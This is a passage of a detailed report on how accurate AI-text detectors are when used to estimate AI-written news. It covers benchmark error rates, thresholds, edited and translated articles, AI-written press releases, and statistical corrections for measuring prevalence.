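The table gives the share of human passages wrongly flagged, followed by the share of AI passages missed, averaged over the four AI models.

| Genre (average words, human) | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
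|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.50% / 0.38% | 1.70% / 0.95% | 2.38% / 3.25% | 31% / 34% |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.75% / 0.75% | 2.18% / 3.25% | 1.00% / 4.00% | 52% / 24% |
| Blogs (199) | 0% / 0.38% | 0% / 0.69% | 0.50% / 2.38% | 65% / 15% |
| **News (460)** | **0.08% / 0.17%** | **0.26% / 0.43%** | **1.00% / 0.75%** | **78% / 10%** |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0.13% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 69% / 4% |
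| Novels (967) | 0% / 0% | 0.25% / 0.20% | 0.45% / 0.95% | 53% / 12% |

Of the 1,200 AI-written news articles, Pangram missed two and GPTZero missed nine. All three commercial detectors did worst on reviews, the shortest texts. On news, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it tended to score human articles as more machine-like than AI ones.

The commercial detectors' results on news differ by very few articles. A false-positive rate of 0.08% is less than one article in 300, so it must be an average over several thresholds. If Pangram flagged one human article at the threshold for one AI model and none at the other three, the average would be 0.08%. By the rule of three, even a detector that flagged none of the 300 could have a true rate of up to 1%.

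Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors on about 160 passages of under 50 words per AI model. Pangram still detected nearly all the AI-written passages, except for news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. A study that includes news alerts or one-paragraph briefs therefore can't rely on the detection rates for full articles.

### The threshold problem

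Youden's method makes every detector look better than it would in use, because it picks the threshold that works best on the same passages used to test the detector. The chosen thresholds vary widely. Pangram's was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews, 0.24 for news and 1.0 for novels. A researcher with a collection of unlabelled articles cannot find these values.

With a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Originality.ai missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages, compared with at most 4.4% in any genre at the tuned thresholds. Pangram flagged no human passages at 0.5 and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. GPTZero missed fewer than Pangram for three of the four AI models (0.25% for GPT-4.1, for example), but it wrongly flagged 14 human passages (0.71%).

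If AI wrote 100 of a newspaper's 10,000 articles, GPTZero would add about 70 wrong flags to at most 100 correct ones. For users who can't accept that many, Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, a limit on the false-positive rate that the user sets in advance:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false accusations, such as 0.5%.
2. For each detector, find a threshold that keeps its false-positive rate on the human sample at or below that limit.
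3. Compare the shares of AI text that the detectors miss at those thresholds.

This is the same principle as setting every detector to one false-positive rate, but the user picks the rate to suit the purpose. The economists suggest a strict cap for schools. With that cap, a detector would seldom flag light AI help with grammar, but it would miss more AI text.

Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much sensitivity. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of passages from most of the AI models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that cap but much better at 1%. RoBERTa missed most AI passages even at the loosest cap.

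GPTZero may have performed poorly because it gave some human-written passages very high scores. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so all 14 wrongly flagged passages scored above 0.9. A threshold close enough to 1 to exclude them would probably exclude many AI passages as well.

The test has only 1,992 human passages, so a detector meets the strictest false-positive cap only if it flags none of them. Its actual false-positive rate could still be 0.15%. On the 300 news articles alone, a 0.5% cap allows one false positive.

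Jabarian and Imas also found Pangram the cheapest, at 2.3 cents per passage, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. At the list price that Desai and colleagues give for Pangram 4.1, a passage of the same average length would cost about 22 cents, so Pangram may no longer be the cheapest.

### Why such tests flatter detectors

Testing a detector on texts from the same source as its training data can inflate its score. The free Pangram model was trained on EditLens, a collection that pairs human texts with versions that AI models wrote or edited, and it is almost perfect on the collection's separate test portion. When Visokay and colleagues left EditLens out of the calculation, the model's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text fell from 0.899 to 0.725.

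An error of that size would distort estimates of AI use. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of the articles in a collection and the detector catches 725 of them. A researcher who believes it catches 89.9% would estimate that AI wrote about 806, almost a fifth too few. Visokay and colleagues kept EditLens for testing Binoculars, which doesn't learn from labelled examples.

Researchers also tend to reuse public test sets. Desai and colleagues included the Jabarian and Imas passages in their collection of 24 benchmarks a year later, and a developer could just as easily train a detector on those passages.

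The prompts are another weakness of these tests. Epoch AI's basic prompts were as short as a request for a story about a lost dog. *Synthetic Sources?* gave GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the first four words of a human text and had them write the rest. Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts, which is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 1.5%. Reporters who use AI are more likely to supply notes, quotations and a press release, and perhaps a house style.

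Articles that a model writes from only a topic can contain giveaways that articles written from a reporter's notes would lack. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write news articles from only a topic and a length, then asked other models which company's model had written each one. In their explanations, these other models cited invented names and quotations as typical of Gemini. Articles written from notes would have real ones.

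Graphite's procedure also resembles Pangram's training. Emi and Spero trained the detector on AI counterparts to human texts, matched in subject and length. A test on new articles made in much the same way measures performance on the kind of AI text most like the detector's training data.

The age of the generating models also matters, though older models aren't always easier to detect. RAID (Dugan et al., 2024) covers research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts, news and other text, and most of its AI texts come from models of about 2023. Binoculars and the free Pangram model each caught only about 72% of these AI texts. The commercial Pangram 4 did better but still missed about 13%, judging by the overlap between its misses and the free model's. Glickenhaus and colleagues reported a miss rate of 0.34% for the same detector in 2026, about a fortieth of the rate on RAID.

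Current detectors therefore seem to miss more text from some older models than from recent ones, perhaps because developers concentrate on recent models. Detectors also have trouble with newly released models. Pangram's May 2026 update, for example, improved its detection of text from Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 and later models. The newest models that Jabarian and Imas used date from 2025, so the low miss rates they measured are weak evidence about articles written with GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

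Visokay and colleagues found sensitivities from 0.660 to 1.000 for the free Pangram model and from 0.363 to 0.727 for Binoculars on English test sets that the detectors had not trained on. If the free model correctly flags 1,000 articles in a collection, the collection could contain between 1,000 and about 1,500 AI-written articles, depending on which test set it resembles most. For Binoculars, the range would be about 1,400 to 2,750. The real web pages in the study pointed to an even lower sensitivity for Binoculars than the test sets did, which is direct evidence that benchmarks can overstate a detector's sensitivity.

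Many writers also revise what a model writes. Graphite didn't test these edited drafts, and lists this among the limits of its study. Deliberately disguised text is even harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the detector and the method of disguise.

### A test on fresh news

Desai and colleagues tested five general-purpose language models as detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. The articles were published after all five models were released, so the models could not have seen them in training. The team did not know which articles were AI-written, so they used Pangram 4.1's labels as the reference. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human. The sample contains no articles that Pangram labelled mixed, so the 18.8% labelled AI is not an estimate of AI use in American news.

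The table gives the results for four of the models. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Detector | Flagged among Pangram's 188 AI articles | Flagged among Pangram's 812 human articles | Agreement with Pangram | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179 (95.2%) | 15 (1.8%) | 97.6% | 194 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 147 (78.2%) | 4 (0.5%) | 95.5% | 151 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 145 (77.1%) | 28 (3.4%) | 92.9% | 173 |
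| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 141 (75.0%) | 167 (20.6%) | 78.6% | 308 |

The fifth model flagged all 188 articles that Pangram labeled AI and 5.0% of those Pangram labeled human, about 229 in total. The five models flagged between 15% and 31% of the same set of articles. The agreement column is not very informative by itself, because a program that labeled every article human would agree with Pangram on 81.2% of them, more than DeepSeek did.

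Two of the models, Opus 5.5 and Carbon, did much worse on the news articles than on the benchmarks. They caught 98.6% and 97.3% of the fully AI-written benchmark texts, respectively, but each flagged fewer than 80% of the news articles that Pangram labelled AI. Wrong flags by Pangram are unlikely to explain much of this, because it flagged none of 9,687 human texts in the same study. Pangram would have to do far worse on current news for even ten of the 188 articles to be human-written. More probably, a person and a model produced many of the disputed articles together, and Carbon and Opus judged that less than half of the wording was AI-written. Benchmarks of fully AI-written text leave such articles out.

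The team ran a similar test on 200 stories and generated the AI ones itself, so their origin was certain. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified who wrote the prose in 98.7% and 96.5% of cases, at most 1.6 percentage points below their accuracy on older fiction. The same two models had written the AI stories, but that doesn't seem to have helped them, since both rated GPT-6.1 Sol's stories as more machine-like than Opus's. These results suggest that detection carries over to fresh text, but only to text made in the same way as the benchmarks.

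### Why agreement with Pangram is not accuracy

A test that treats one detector's labels as correct can't reveal that detector's errors. Suppose AI wrote 240 of 1,000 news articles and the detector Pangram caught 188 of them. If the test used Pangram's labels, a copy of Pangram would get a perfect score despite missing 52 AI-written articles. A better detector that found all 240 would appear to have 52 false positives, a rate of 6.4%.

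Pangram probably missed some AI articles. It missed 3.3% of fully AI-written texts on the benchmarks, and at that rate it would have missed about six among the 812. Some of the 15 articles that Fable 5.2 flagged among the 812 may therefore be AI-written. Pangram probably missed more than six if news contains more edited text than the benchmarks do.

Shared errors are harder to find. If Pangram and all five models mistook the same AI article for human writing, the error would count as a success for all of them. Detectors with different designs tend to miss some of the same texts, as Visokay and colleagues found for Binoculars and the free Pangram model.

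Five models from several companies, none trained specially for this task, are very unlikely to have picked out most of the same 188 articles by chance. Their agreement is still good evidence that these articles have something in common, most plausibly AI involvement, but it is much weaker evidence of how many AI articles the sample contains.

### Who runs the tests

Companies often publish tests of their own products. Emi and Spero, both of Pangram Labs, reported in 2024 that their detector was 99% accurate and that no commercial competitor reached 95%. GPTZero missed 10% of the AI-written texts they chose. In Graphite's test two years later, GPTZero missed 0.07% and Pangram 1.40%. GPTZero had changed in the meantime, and Graphite counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI, so both results could be right. Still, the ranking of the two detectors differed depending on who ran the test.

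Outside research can also have ties to detector companies. Emi co-wrote the study by Desai and colleagues, which used his company's labels as its reference. Jenna Russell, another co-author of that study, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report and led the audit of American newspapers, which relied on Pangram. Much of the evidence on AI in the news therefore comes from a small group of people who work with one detector company.

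The tests without such authors also mostly support Pangram. Jabarian and Imas ranked it first, and Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 old web pages. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no wrong flags and missed no text generated with basic prompts. The exception is Graphite, which received access from all three companies whose detectors it tested. In its test, GPTZero did better than Pangram on both wrong flags and misses.

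### Expert readers

Human readers can provide a check that doesn't depend on a detector company's training data, but Loth and colleagues found that most people aren't good enough at recognizing machine-written text. People who often use language models for their own writing do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired such people to read 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five of these readers was wrong on only one article, better than most of the detectors in the same test.

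One error in 300 gives a 95% interval of 0.06% to 1.9% for the error rate, so the test is too small to show that the readers would be reliable at a newspaper where AI writes 1% of the articles. The AI articles came from models current in early 2025, and readers, like detectors, may need time to learn to recognize text from newer ones.

Jabarian and Imas point out that expert reading can't keep up with the volume of text that needs screening. Five people each reading 1,000 news articles, at five minutes an article, would need more than 400 hours in total. Reading only the 24 articles on which Pangram and Fable 5.2 disagreed would take them ten hours and help to show which detector was wrong. They would also need to read some of the articles that both detectors labelled human, because any machine-written articles that both missed would be among them.

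## Edited, translated and templated articles

The tests described so far mostly used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a language model. Many news articles are edited, translated or built from templates, so a detector's flag on one of them can mean several things.

| How the article came about | Who decided what it says | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, revised by a reporter | AI and the reporter | AI and the reporter |
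| Reporter's draft, polished by AI | The reporter | The reporter and AI |
| Reporter's article, translated by AI | The reporter | AI |
| Reporter's story with an AI-written quotation or press-release passage | The reporter and a source | The reporter, except in that passage |
| Fixed template, filled from a data feed | The template's writer | The template's writer |
| Reporter's article, based on an AI outline | AI | The reporter |

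The detectors used on news measure wording, so they cannot recognise the last case. Desai and colleagues tested it with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 labelled 96% of these stories human, which is correct for the prose. When the team separately asked language models who had come up with the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly for 98% of the stories, GPT-6.1 Sol for 72% and Gemini 4 Argon for 30%. (The percentages are all even, so there were probably only 50 stories.) Studies that use prose detectors will therefore miss stories that reporters write themselves from a chatbot's angle and outline.

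Detectors can flag templated articles even when no language model was involved, as with the weather templates in the Penn State study. A simple check is to run the detector on the same outlet's forecasts from before 2022. If it flags those too, the template's wording is the likely cause.

The other cases produce mixed texts. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) divides these into separable and blended texts, which it calls heterogeneous and homogeneous. If a reporter writes a story and a chatbot adds a paragraph of background, the text is separable because each sentence has one author. If a chatbot paraphrases the whole story, the text is blended. Every sentence has the reporter's content in the model's wording, so nobody can sort the sentences into human and AI.

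### How EditLens scores AI editing

EditLens is a trained detector for blended text. It estimates how much an AI has changed a human text, on a scale from 0 to 1, without access to the original. Thai and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They collected human texts from before 2022, including news stories, and had language models edit them. The 303 editing instructions ranged from correcting grammar to rewriting everything in different words.
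2. They measured the distance between each original and its edited version. One measure converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and takes one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors.
3. They rescaled the distance, d. A distance of 0.03 or less counts as no AI editing and scores 0. A distance of 0.15 or more counts as fully AI-generated and scores 1. In between, the score is (d − 0.03) ÷ 0.12, so a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5.
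4. They trained a language model to predict this score from the edited text alone.

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the text seems to be about halfway between an untouched original and a full rewrite, not that AI wrote half of the words.

The cosine distance agrees moderately well with human judgement. Three people compared 100 pairs of edited texts and chose the text in each pair with more AI editing. Their agreement with the cosine distance was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Thai and colleagues also tried a measure that counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. It ignores deletions, so it would register no editing if an AI only shortened a reporter's story.

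Thai and colleagues ran nine standard commands from the writing assistant Grammarly on human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. Detectors would therefore mostly miss AI proofreading in a newsroom but not AI summaries. A single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but hardly changed the score of an AI text.

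When experts edited AI-written texts, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. With that average drop, an AI draft that started at 0.9 would end at 0.57. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a smaller version of EditLens and treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores up to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. By those cutoffs, the revised draft would count as AI-edited, the same label as a reporter's draft that AI had polished. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a method that tries to distinguish the two cases by modelling a text's creator and editor separately, but the news studies don't use it.

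A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (2026) scores AI editing word by word and treats the total as scope multiplied by intensity. An article with a fifth of its text completely rewritten and one lightly polished throughout could both score 0.2. Its totals rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

### How an article gets the label "mixed"

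Pangram 2.0, which Russell and colleagues used for their newspaper audit, labelled a text mixed when it classified some segments as AI and others as human. This works when the AI and human passages can be separated. On text that blended the two, the Pangram version that Thai and colleagues tested almost always gave a score close to 0 or close to 1, so a reporter's article that AI had polished throughout would tend to be labelled wholly human or wholly AI.

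Pangram 3.0 changed this by sorting text into human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI-generated, and it analyses the segments of longer documents separately, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. Thai (2026) says in *Introducing Pangram 3.2* that all the 3.x versions so far use the EditLens architecture. Labels from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the same article. The newspaper team reports on its website, AI News Audit (2025), that it rescored its 2025 articles with Pangram 3.3 in May 2026, but the original paper's figures come from version 2.0.

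GPTZero gives a probability for each of its three labels but not the amount of editing. Thai and colleagues took its most probable label and compared it with Pangram and EditLens on human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. GPTZero put 74.7% in the right class, Pangram 73.0% and EditLens 90.2%. GPTZero was nearly perfect at telling fully human from fully AI texts, and most of its errors involved edited ones. Three of the four people behind EditLens work at Pangram Labs, and the test texts were made in the same way as the training texts, so EditLens's lead is probably smaller on other material.

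A mixed label can also be a mistake. Pangram says that the version before 3.3 sometimes labelled AI texts of more than 2,000 words as mixed because it misclassified the later segments as human. The surrounding text can also affect the result. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a test on a published French article that openly attributes many passages to ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 rated the document 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another test, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed.

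### What counts as AI-written

Researchers also disagree about how much AI involvement should count. According to *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), they have no common understanding of which uses of AI are harmful, and datasets often use their own criteria.

If a reporter writes seven of an article's ten segments and AI writes the other three, Russell and colleagues would count the article as AI use, because they include mixed articles. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) would label it "substantial AI", the term it uses for books in which Pangram marks more than 25% of text windows as something other than human. Graphite would not count it, because it requires AI to account for more than half of the text. Desai and colleagues also set the limit at half and would class the prose as human.

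The definitions differ even more for light editing. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used includes human texts that a model had edited lightly, changing a median of 2% of the words, and counts them as AI prose. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after heavier editing. The team therefore did not score Pangram on human texts that a model had edited or rewritten, because an apparent error might only be a difference of definition. They did score the general-purpose models on these texts. Claude Fable 5.2 classed 81% of them as AI prose, Claude Opus 5.5 78% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53%.

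The web studies use different thresholds again. Bestvater and colleagues used a score of 0.2 on the free Pangram model, the smaller version of EditLens, and describe the pages they flagged as "likely written or substantially edited by AI". If scores between 0.16 and 0.63 mean AI-edited, AI had probably only lightly edited some of those pages.

### The newspaper cross-check

Russell and colleagues compared Pangram 2.0 with GPTZero on 1,000 articles drawn from their own newspaper dataset, 500 that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. They left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, and counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI.

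| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pangram: human** | 490 | 10 |
| **Pangram: AI** | 108 | 392 |

The detectors agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Because Pangram had labelled exactly half of the sample AI, they would agree on 50% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.882 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.764. (The paper gives the agreement on Pangram's human articles as 98.4%, but the table makes it 98.0%.)

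Of the 118 disagreements, 108 are articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Pangram's false positives can explain only a few of these. Pangram labelled about 9,800 of the audit's 186,507 articles fully AI. At the 0.1% false-positive rate measured on old opinion pieces, about 170 of the 9,800 would be human-written, or roughly 9 in a sample of 500. GPTZero's usual miss rate also explains only a few, since it missed just 9 of 1,200 fully AI-written news articles in the test by Jabarian and Imas.

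Most of the 108 articles therefore probably differ from the fully AI-written articles in benchmarks. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors treat mixed text differently. If AI had rewritten a reporter's draft, Pangram 2.0 might well have scored the whole article as AI while GPTZero classified it as human. This is less certain because GPTZero flagged more lightly polished texts than Pangram did in a test described below. Expert readers could help settle the question by examining the 108 articles.

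The balanced sample is also misleading about where the detectors would disagree most in the full collection. Pangram labelled about 169,000 of the audit's articles human. If GPTZero flagged 2% of those, as it did in the sample, it alone would flag about 3,400 articles (between 1,800 and 6,200, because the 2% is based on only ten articles). Pangram alone would flag about 2,100, and both detectors would flag about 7,700. Many of the 3,400 would probably be false positives, because GPTZero wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written news articles in the test by Jabarian and Imas.

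### Co-written and polished text

Zero-shot detectors do much worse on text that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested this on AITDNA, which was introduced in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* and contains 258 English essays and scientific texts that people wrote with the help of current language models. In the median text, the models produced 77% of the words or word pieces.

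| Detector | Fully AI-written texts caught (RAID) | Co-written texts caught (AITDNA) |
|---|---|---|
| Free Pangram model | 72.0% | 94.2% |
| Binoculars | 72.7% | 34.1% |

The percentages for AITDNA correspond to 243 and 88 of the 258 texts. With these counts, the correlation of 0.18 between the detectors' misses is possible only if Binoculars caught no text that the free Pangram model had missed. Adding Binoculars to the Pangram model would therefore not have detected any more texts in this collection.

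The gap comes from how the detectors work. Binoculars averages predictability over the whole text, so a person's less predictable words push the score back towards human. A trained detector can learn specific traces of editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. Words like these can show that AI edited an article even if the reporter wrote most of its sentences.

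This has a large effect on votes. Suppose a study uses two zero-shot detectors that each catch 73% of fully AI-written articles and 34% of co-written ones, and a trained detector that catches 95% of both. If their misses are independent, a two-of-three vote catches 91% of the fully AI-written articles but only 54% of the co-written ones. If the two zero-shot detectors catch exactly the same articles, the figures are 73% and 34%. Such a vote, like the one Ansari and colleagues used, mostly counts fully AI-written articles, so its result isn't directly comparable with a count that includes mixed articles.

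Detector results for AI-polished text are harder to interpret, because people disagree about whether such text counts as AI-written. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human texts to 11 different degrees. They removed versions that strayed too far from the original meaning and ran twelve detectors on the remaining 14,700 or so. After Llama 2 made "extremely minor" edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

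Many of the detectors responded to whether a text had been edited but not to how much. RoBERTa-large, an older classifier, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the polishing model had been told to change 1% or 75% of the words, so it would miss most AI-polished articles in a vote among detectors.

Saha and Feizi count flags on lightly polished texts as false positives, whereas Desai and colleagues' benchmark counts such texts as AI prose. The edits may also have been heavier than the instructions suggest. Saha and Feizi found that detectors flagged text polished by Llama 2 more often than text polished by newer models, and they describe this as a bias against older and smaller models. But they discarded 38% of Llama 2's versions in the main set because the meaning had changed too much, compared with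 4% of GPT-4o's, so detectors may have flagged Llama 2's texts more often because it rewrote more.

The same problem affects *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025), which used ten models to polish 400 Arabic news and blog articles from 2020 or earlier. The researchers checked 100 of the articles by hand with the commercial detector Originality.ai, which labelled 92 of the originals human. After some models polished the articles with an instruction to change 10% of the text, it labelled only 12 human.

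The study used Jaccard similarity to measure how much each model actually changed the text. This is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model replaces a share r of the words, the similarity is (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r), so we can estimate r from the published values.

| Model told to change 10% | Words replaced (estimate) | Articles still labelled human, of 100 |
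|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 90 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 60 |
| Llama 4 | 21% | 71 |
| Mistral | 21% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 12 |

Originality.ai's verdicts hardly changed when the editing was truly light. With heavier editing, the model that did the editing mattered as much as the number of words changed, as the results for Llama 4 and Mistral show. The paper reports ten identical results for the 10% and 25% settings, although the texts differed, so one of the two columns may be a copying error.

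### Translated articles

Russell and colleagues found much more AI use in non-English articles than in English ones, and checked whether machine translation could be the cause. They took 300 English articles, of which Pangram had labelled 100 human, 100 mixed and 100 AI. They used GPT-4.1 to translate each article into 12 languages, then scored the 3,600 translations with Pangram.

Translations got the same verdict as their English originals, human or AI use, in 83.2% of cases, so about 600 verdicts changed. Most of these changed from AI use to human, and the AI scores fell by 13% on average. Part of this imbalance comes from the study's design, because 200 of the 300 originals were flagged for AI use and only 100 were not. But Russell and colleagues describe changes from AI use to human as far more common than the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant in every language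 except Japanese.

The effect was largest in Vietnamese, where 74.7% of the verdicts stayed the same. It was small in Spanish and Portuguese, where at least 88% did. Most of the audit's non-English articles are in Spanish, so translation by a model like GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have caused the high rate of AI use found among them, and may have hidden some AI use.

The result holds for one translator and one version of Pangram. Pangram reports that version 3.3 is slightly more likely than its predecessor to wrongly flag human text that has passed through Google Translate. Translation is another case where it is unclear what counts as AI-written. When a newsroom has AI translate a reporter's story, a model chooses every word of the translation, yet most such articles would be labelled human.

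### Quotations and press releases

AI text can also reach a newspaper through its sources. Russell and colleagues found a story in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a local paper, that Pangram labelled human although it contained a quotation that looked AI-generated. The reporter probably received the quotation in writing and may not have known its origin. One such quotation is usually too short to change a whole article's label, but a paper that prints a press release in full also prints any AI text in it.

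Aerts (2026), in *Half of Press Releases Now Use AI*, reports the most recent figures on press releases. Her company, the detector vendor Pangram Labs, scanned 178,672 English releases published over 12 months by PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. Pangram found AI text in 34% of them, and the weekly share rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. Of the 61,523 flagged releases, three-quarters were mixed and a quarter were fully AI-written. One marketing company, HelloNation, issued 2,198 of the 15,205 fully AI-written releases, about one in seven.

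Other evidence suggests that AI is common in press releases. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* describes an earlier academic study of three distribution services after ChatGPT's launch. The study estimated the share from word frequencies instead of using a detector, and Aerts argues that the estimate was too high. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) surveyed nearly 1,000 communications professionals, so its figure is a share of people, not of releases.

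If a local newspaper printed ten press releases among every 100 items, about five of the ten would contain AI text at the June 2026 rate, even if nobody on the staff had used a chatbot. A detector cannot distinguish these from articles that the newspaper's reporters wrote with AI. Researchers could identify many of them by searching the press release distributors' archives for the wording of flagged articles.

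## From flagged articles to a corrected share

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the share of articles that are AI-written from the share the detector flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it applies unchanged to text detectors.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the prevalence, s the detector's sensitivity and r its false-positive rate. The detector flags a fraction s of the AI-written articles and a fraction r of the human-written ones, so the flagged share f is

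f = s × p + r × (1 − p) = r + (s − r) × p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f − r) ÷ (s − r)

If people wrote every article, the flagged share would equal r, and if AI wrote every article, it would equal s. The formula calculates how far the observed share lies along the range from r to s.

Russell and colleagues' newspaper audit provides two flagged shares to correct. Their detector flagged 9.1% of all 186,507 articles and 0.71% (about 72) of the 10,129 news articles from the three national newspapers.

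| Flagged share | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (all newspapers) | 98% | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 9.1% | 98% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 9.1% | 72% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.71% (national news) | 98% | 0.1% | 0.62% |
| 0.71% | 72% | 0.1% | 0.85% |
| 0.71% | 98% | 1.8% | −1.1% |

These error rates come from real tests. The 0.1% is Pangram's rate on old opinion pieces, and the 1.8% is its rate on Graphite's web articles. A sensitivity of 98% is typical of commercial detectors on articles written entirely by AI, and the free Pangram model achieved 72% on the RAID benchmark.

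For the whole audit, the corrected share depends more on sensitivity than on the false-positive rate. Lowering sensitivity from 98% to 72% raises the share by 3.3 points, while raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.8% lowers it by 1.6. For national news, the corrected share depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

The negative share is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. Graphite's false-positive rate of 1.8% can't apply to the national articles, because the detector would then have flagged at least 1.8% of them, and it flagged 0.71%. The false-positive rate for a kind of text can't be higher than the share of that text flagged, since wrong flags can't outnumber all flags. If the rate at local newspapers were also at most 0.71%, the corrected share for the whole audit would be at least 8.6%. The detector may do worse on local papers, which could carry more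 templated items.

Researchers sometimes replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, when it applies the formula to a classifier that judges whether two review comments make the same point. This is reasonable for one estimate, but it makes an average over many newspapers too high. At newspapers that use no AI, chance pushes some estimates above zero and others below, and the replacement raises the low ones without reducing the high ones.

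The 98% detection rate also doesn't cover mixed articles, which made up about 43% of those flagged. Nobody has measured how many mixed news articles Pangram 2.0 missed. If it caught 98% of the fully AI-written articles but only 60% of the mixed ones, about 11.8% of all articles would have been at least partly AI-written.

### Uncertain error rates

Covid-19 researchers faced the same problem in April 2020, when a team tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and 1.5% of the tests came back positive. The test's false-positive rate was about 0.5%, according to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020). The formula gives a share of around 1%, but the false-positive rate was an estimate from a few hundred samples. When the paper accounted for that uncertainty, the distribution of plausible prevalences widened and gained a second peak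 at zero.

*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that the survey was compatible with no infections at all if the false-positive rate was high enough. It favoured a prevalence of 0.4% to 1.8%, partly because the county had known cases, which ruled out zero. News researchers can't rule out zero in the same way for a newspaper that says it doesn't use AI.

The Santa Clara team responded by collecting more samples known to be negative. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reports 3 false positives in 371 samples at first and 16 in 3,324 later. This narrows the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate from 0.3–2.3% to 0.3–0.8%. False positives could explain all of the survey's positive results under the first interval, but only about half under the second.

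The correction is more reliable for the national newspapers, because Russell and colleagues checked 5,029 old opinion pieces. The interval for Pangram's false-positive rate on those pieces, 0.04% to 0.23%, gives a corrected share between 0.49% and 0.68%. That range assumes that Pangram wrongly flags news as rarely as opinion, and it leaves out the sampling error in the flagged share of 0.71%.

A bootstrap combines these sources of error by repeating the whole calculation on simulated data. The procedure in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, carried over to newspapers, would run as follows:

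1. Draw newspapers at random from the collection, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and calculate the flagged share of their articles.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and a new false-positive rate at random, with a spread that matches the size of the samples behind them.
3. Put the three numbers into the Rogan-Gladen formula.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

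Drawing whole newspapers instead of single articles matters because articles from the same newspaper resemble each other. The interval still accounts only for chance variation, not for error from a control sample of the wrong kind of text.

When the true share is around one in a thousand, better intervals hardly help. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for rare mentions of pregnancy, notes that almost any false-positive rate then produces more wrong flags than true cases. The study avoids this by screening the reports and applying the correction only to those that pass, 78% of which are true cases. It separately estimates how many cases the screen missed. A newspaper study could do the same by having expert readers check all 72 flagged national articles and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

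### Why a tenfold rise is not a prevalence

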